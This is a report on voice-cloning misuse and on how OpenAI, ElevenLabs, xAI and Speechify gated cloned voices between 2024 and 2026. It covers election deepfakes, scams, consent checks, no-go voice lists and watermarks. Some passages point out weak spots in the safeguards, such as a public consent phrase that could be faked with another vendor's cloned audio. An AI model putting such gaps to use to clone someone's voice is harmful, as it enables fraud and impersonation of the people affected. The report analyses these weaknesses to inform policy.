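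The robocall made OpenAI's worry about elections look reasonable. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had warned of something much worse, a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, in what "was supposed to be" the first AI election. But at least one campaign linked to ElevenLabs reached hardly anyone.

Three weeks after the US election, Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) described a Russian effort to weaken support for Ukraine and increase anxiety about the election. The security firm attributed the effort to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company that works for the Russian presidential administration. In a sample of 400 social media accounts, its analysts found 1,190 videos with 233 different scripts. Many had AI voiceovers, very likely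 made with several commercial tools, including ElevenLabs. The videos attracted very little engagement, and Recorded Future judged that they very likely had minimal impact on public opinion.

The voiceovers were narrated in the style of news reports, in six languages. In the English videos with a human narrator, listeners could typically hear a Russian accent, so synthetic speech made the material more presentable. Preset voices, which OpenAI was already selling, would have been good enough for this. The case is therefore better evidence of the risks of selling synthetic speech in general than of the risks of selling cloning. In May 2024, OpenAI had reported that people behind part of the same activity were also using ChatGPT to write and translate comments.

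Operation Undercut may have failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its voices, such as weak distribution. A fake recording did spread widely shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023. In it, a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The leader lost, but Huo notes that it is difficult to determine whether the recording influenced the result.

*Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Surfshark, which sells privacy software, has counted 235 election-related deepfake incidents in news reports from 46 countries, including 87 incidents in the United States. Not all of these involve voice clones, and the count doesn't measure how many voters believed the deepfakes.

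Voice fakes continued after 2024. EDMO Ireland, a group that monitors disinformation, reported that during Ireland's 2025 presidential campaign a fabricated news bulletin announced the withdrawal of the candidate Catherine Connolly, followed by AI-generated footage of her appearing to confirm it. Operation Undercut was still active before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. In *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections*, Recorded Future again judged substantial success unlikely.

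By the American midterms of 2026, fraudsters were using AI-generated voices, images and messages to impersonate candidates and solicit fake donations, according to an FBI warning reported in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). The same month, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported on a scam that used a specific sheriff's voice. These cases show that voice cloning remains useful to criminals, but they count against ElevenLabs only if someone can establish that its software produced the voice.

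### Why the cases are hard to count

Misuse is easier to trace to ElevenLabs' software than to its competitors'. Recorded Future suspected that Operation Undercut used several commercial tools, but it named only ElevenLabs. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Recorded Future's researchers had submitted clips to ElevenLabs' public classifier and got a match. A vendor without a public detector, such as OpenAI, could have supplied many of the voiceovers without being named.

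This makes ElevenLabs look worse than its rivals, and to some extent it is being punished for its openness. But the known cases must understate the total misuse of its software. The classifier missed the Biden call until Pindrop had cleaned the recording, and few phone scam victims have access to forensic analysis. Chatbots are not much help either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

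Loss figures are even less specific. In a complaint about Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America cited more than $7.7 billion in reported losses among older Americans in 2025. That total covers many kinds of scams, and nobody has worked out what share involved a cloned voice, let alone one made with a particular company's tool.

It is also unclear what to compare the cases with. Staniszewski told Bloomberg in January 2024 that 99% of the uses ElevenLabs saw were positive, and the company said it had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous twelve months. If the other 1% of uses also made up 1% of the audio, that would be more than a year of objectionable speech. This estimate is crude, but it shows that a small percentage of uses can still amount to a great deal of abuse. The 99% is the company's own figure, and a handful of documented scandals cannot confirm or refute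 it.

There is almost no evidence about misuse of Voice Engine's custom voices. The Center for Countering Digital Hate excluded them because it considered only tools that the public could use. Only about ten approved partners had access, so a lack of known scandals would be expected whether OpenAI's technical safeguards were excellent or poor. The absence of known scandals is evidence that gated access limits exposure, but not that OpenAI could have released the model safely.

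Nobody observed the alternatives either, because OpenAI never carried out its plan to admit 100 developers and ElevenLabs never withdrew its cloning tool. If ElevenLabs had withdrawn it before January 2024, Kramer's magician might have used another company's tool. Four months later, PlayHT and Speechify produced convincing fakes of Biden in every run. But Kramer wanted the audio the same day and told investigators he had picked someone who "could do it fast", so he might have dropped the idea if the available tools had been less convenient.

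## How far apart are the two companies' rules in 2026?

Both companies have changed their rules since March 2024. OpenAI now sells cloned voices to some business customers, and ElevenLabs has added checks that it lacked when the Biden robocall went out.

### OpenAI's route from Voice Engine to Custom Voices

In June 2024, OpenAI extended its caution to a newer kind of model by restricting GPT-4o to preset voices. It wrote that the model allowed interactions that Voice Engine could not support, and that GPT-4o's audio brought new risks, "particularly in voice generation". Because other models could now produce speech too, the number of Voice Engine partners no longer fully measured OpenAI's restraint.

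In May 2025, when custom voices were still restricted, BGR quoted a statement OpenAI had given to TechCrunch. OpenAI said it was learning from partners' uses, which included speech therapy, language learning, customer support and video game characters. The March 2024 post did not mention customer support or games, and neither use involves restoring a lost voice.

The next change came on 22 December 2025, when Salama (2025) announced "broader access to Custom Voices" in *Updates for developers building with voice*, on OpenAI's developer site. The draft announcement of March 2024 had favoured applications with a social benefit, but Salama presented the product as a way for organisations to reach customers in a distinctive brand voice. To keep its use safe, OpenAI restricted it to "eligible customers", who had to go through an account director or the sales team. Salama did not say how many customers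 had access before or after the change, so it is hard to tell how much access grew.

Custom Voices may use some of Voice Engine's technology or none of it. OpenAI called Voice Engine "Custom Voices" in the unpublished draft, and in June 2024 it described Voice Engine as a model that could create custom voices. But neither Salama's post nor OpenAI's current guide to Custom Voices mentions Voice Engine, and Salama credits the improvements in cloned voices to newer speech models. OpenAI still chooses customers one by one, as it did with Voice Engine.

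ElevenLabs' comparison page, online in March 2026, discusses only Voice Engine. It leaves out Custom Voices, which OpenAI had opened to more customers three months earlier, and the omission favours ElevenLabs.

### How a customer clones a voice with OpenAI

The October 2026 documentation from OpenAI sets out the procedure for cloning a recorded voice:

1. The customer contacts the sales team, which enables the feature if the organisation is eligible. OpenAI does not list the criteria in the guide.
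2. The speaker records a consent statement, which begins "I am the owner of this voice" and permits OpenAI to build a synthetic version. OpenAI supplies the wording in 16 languages, and any departure from the script makes the upload fail.
3. The customer uploads a second recording, at most 60 seconds long, for the model to imitate. It must come from the person who gave consent.
4. OpenAI returns an identifier that the customer's software uses to call up the voice. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

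The speaker doesn't have to be the customer. A company can hire an actor, as OpenAI did for its presets, and one consent recording covers repeated attempts to clone that actor's voice.

OpenAI's consent check looks weaker than the one it was testing in 2024, when users read randomly generated text aloud. The consent phrase is now public and the customer uploads a recording of it, so an impostor could generate that recording with another company's cloning tool, as researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate did to pass similar checks. Comparing the consent recording with the voice sample would not help if both contained the same stolen voice. OpenAI may screen uploads for synthetic speech, but the guide does not describe such a test.

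OpenAI's sales team probably does more to keep impostors out than the consent phrase does, because a fraudster would first need an organisation that OpenAI was willing to approve. OpenAI also refuses to create voices for customers under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which it doesn't store their data. That suggests it keeps material that could help an investigation, whereas in 2024 it said that Voice Engine discarded each sample after use.

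OpenAI's guide does not include a no-go voice list. In 2024 the company called for such a list in any broad deployment, so it can still argue that a product for selected customers does not need one. Sales staff can also turn away a customer whose purpose seems suspicious. But the guide describes no filter that would recognise a president's voice once a customer has access.

A cloned voice can now hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published on 10 September, introduced a model that listens and speaks at the same time, can handle phone calls, and costs $0.05 a minute. Approved customers can give it a cloned voice if the voice has an English accent. An impostor could use this tool to answer a victim's questions, which Kramer's recording could not do. That is a good reason to keep the approval step, even though robocalls and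 scams no longer depend on OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI dropped the approval step for voices that do not come from a recording. Any customer of its developer interface can describe a voice, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and OpenAI generates one to match. Creating these voices is free, and an organisation can have up to 100, but they work only with GPT-Live. Customers may not ask for a child's voice or an imitation of a named person or fictional character. They must also tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated.

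This supports part of Olson's argument that many of the uses OpenAI advertised did not require copying anyone. A business can now give its assistant a distinctive voice without involving a real speaker. Someone might try to evade the rule by describing a celebrity's voice without naming the celebrity, but a few adjectives give the model much less information than a recording does.

### What ElevenLabs sells and whom it blocks

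At ElevenLabs, a customer can still start cloning without talking to anyone. According to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*, instant cloning costs $6 a month in November 2026, with the first month at $1. Professional cloning starts at $22 a month. The $6 plan allows 10 custom voices, half of OpenAI's limit, and the $990 Business plan allows 2,200.

ElevenLabs' *AI voice cloning from a few seconds of audio* advertises instant clones from a 10-second recording, less than the 15 seconds Voice Engine needed. Ten seconds is the minimum, but ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one to two minutes of clear speech.

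ElevenLabs offers self-serve access but does not accept everyone. Before the November 2024 election, ElevenLabs said all cloning customers had to provide contact and payment details, which helped it block accounts linked to fraud or "high-risk geographies". It also banned political campaigning with its tools and any mimicry of candidates or elected officials. The ban appears to have ended its earlier allowance for parody, at least of politicians.

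The no-go voice list has grown a great deal since it covered a few American and British candidates. ElevenLabs says in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) that it screens samples for public officials, candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures", and expands the list as new election campaigns begin. It does not publish the names, so an outsider could find out whether the list now includes the three European politicians it missed in 2024 only by trying to clone their voices.

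The filter also protects some people who may not be famous. In its November 2026 release notes, ElevenLabs describes comparing instant-clone samples with protected voices, some of which are available in its Voice Library, a marketplace where people share their voices. If a sample matches one of these library voices, the software can refuse the clone and direct the customer to the existing voice. This helps voice actors who have joined the marketplace, but most people still depend on the consent check.

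### Who has to pass Voice CAPTCHA?

ElevenLabs' strictest consent check is Voice CAPTCHA, the live reading that its software compares with the uploaded sample. The software generates the script on the spot, so an impostor can't prepare a recording in advance, as they could with OpenAI's fixed phrase. They might still try to disguise their voice in real time.

Professional cloning requires this check, as ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* confirms, but the company's own pages conflict on whether instant cloning does. In its technical explanation of voice cloning, ElevenLabs says both products include a verification step with "voice-captcha technology". Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, also on the company's site, lists only "consent confirmation" for instant clones. Under the instructions for instant cloning, users upload audio, confirm that they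 have the right and consent to clone the voice, and save it. ElevenLabs' *Safety* also mentions mandatory technological verification only for the professional product.

ElevenLabs does have a version of the check for instant cloning. In March 2026 it fixed a fault that had made "the instant voice cloning captcha" unreadable in Hebrew, Thai and several other scripts. ElevenLabs probably requires a live reading for some instant clones and accepts a declaration for others, as the Consumer Reports investigation had suggested. If so, OpenAI is more consistent, because it requires a test for every recorded voice, but its test is easier to cheat than ElevenLabs'.

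ElevenLabs says on its technical page that its verification check cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the person who uploaded it, only that the person "was present and actively participating". The company leaves responsibility for authorised use with the customer.

### Detection after the fact

ElevenLabs still relies on moderation and tracing audio to an account, and it says it refers illegal activity to law enforcement. The main addition in 2026 is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, reported its introduction in June. Anyone can check audio for the watermark with ElevenLabs' free Audio Detector.

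By late 2024 ElevenLabs was attaching signed metadata to its files, but that doesn't help someone who has only a recording of a phone call. A watermark is part of the sound, so it is more likely to survive the call. ElevenLabs gives no figures in its 2026 election post for how well the watermark survives a phone line, so it is unclear whether the watermark would have done better than the classifier on the Biden robocall. The company does promise to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use its classifier, which should give the tool to people who check suspicious clips professionally.

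### Other companies chose self-serve cloning with verification

OpenAI's approval step shows few signs of having become the industry norm. In spring 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, launched a voice-cloning feature also called Custom Voices. According to xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement, the user reads a passphrase aloud, software checks the words in real time, and a second test compares the speaker's voice with the longer recording used for the clone. The clone is ready in under two minutes. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* repeats the company's claim that nobody can clone an existing recording or another person's voice.

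xAI's *Custom Voices* documentation of October 2026 complicates that claim. Users in the United States, except Illinois, can create up to 30 voices for free in the company's web console. Enterprise customers can also create them through the developer interface by uploading an audio file, and the documented request has no field for a passphrase. xAI may check consent in some other way, or rely on its contracts with these customers. If it relies on contracts, its enterprise route resembles OpenAI's gated access, with less verification.

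Speechify, which did badly in both earlier tests, has also become stricter. Its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that on 23 September 2026 the company stopped accepting a form with a name and email address as consent, and now requires a verified "consent challenge". These companies have adopted the speaker verification that OpenAI called for in 2024, but not its practice of choosing every customer.

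### The rules side by side

| Late 2026 | OpenAI: voices from a recording | ElevenLabs: instant cloning | ElevenLabs: professional cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Organisations approved through the sales team | Anyone who pays and passes sign-up screening | The same |
| Price | No creation fee listed in the guide | $6 a month; first month $1 | From $22 a month; first month $11 |
| Audio needed | Up to 60 seconds, plus the consent recording | At least 10 seconds; one to two minutes recommended | At least 30 minutes |
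| Consent check | Fixed phrase, matched to the sample | Declaration; Voice CAPTCHA in at least some cases | Voice CAPTCHA |
| Cloning another person | Allowed if that person records the phrase | Allowed with consent, according to most pages | Not allowed, even with consent |
| No-go voice list | None documented | Officials, candidates, celebrities and others | The same |
| Public detection tool | None described in the guide | Classifier and SynthID detector | The same |

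OpenAI's approval step is the largest remaining difference, and it affects honest users as well as impostors. Someone with a recording of a stranger's voicemail greeting can try to clone the voice with ElevenLabs for a dollar and may only have to tick a box, whereas OpenAI would first have to accept them as a business customer. A person about to lose their voice to an illness can also clone it with ElevenLabs the same day, but it is unclear from OpenAI's guide whether an individual like that could qualify.
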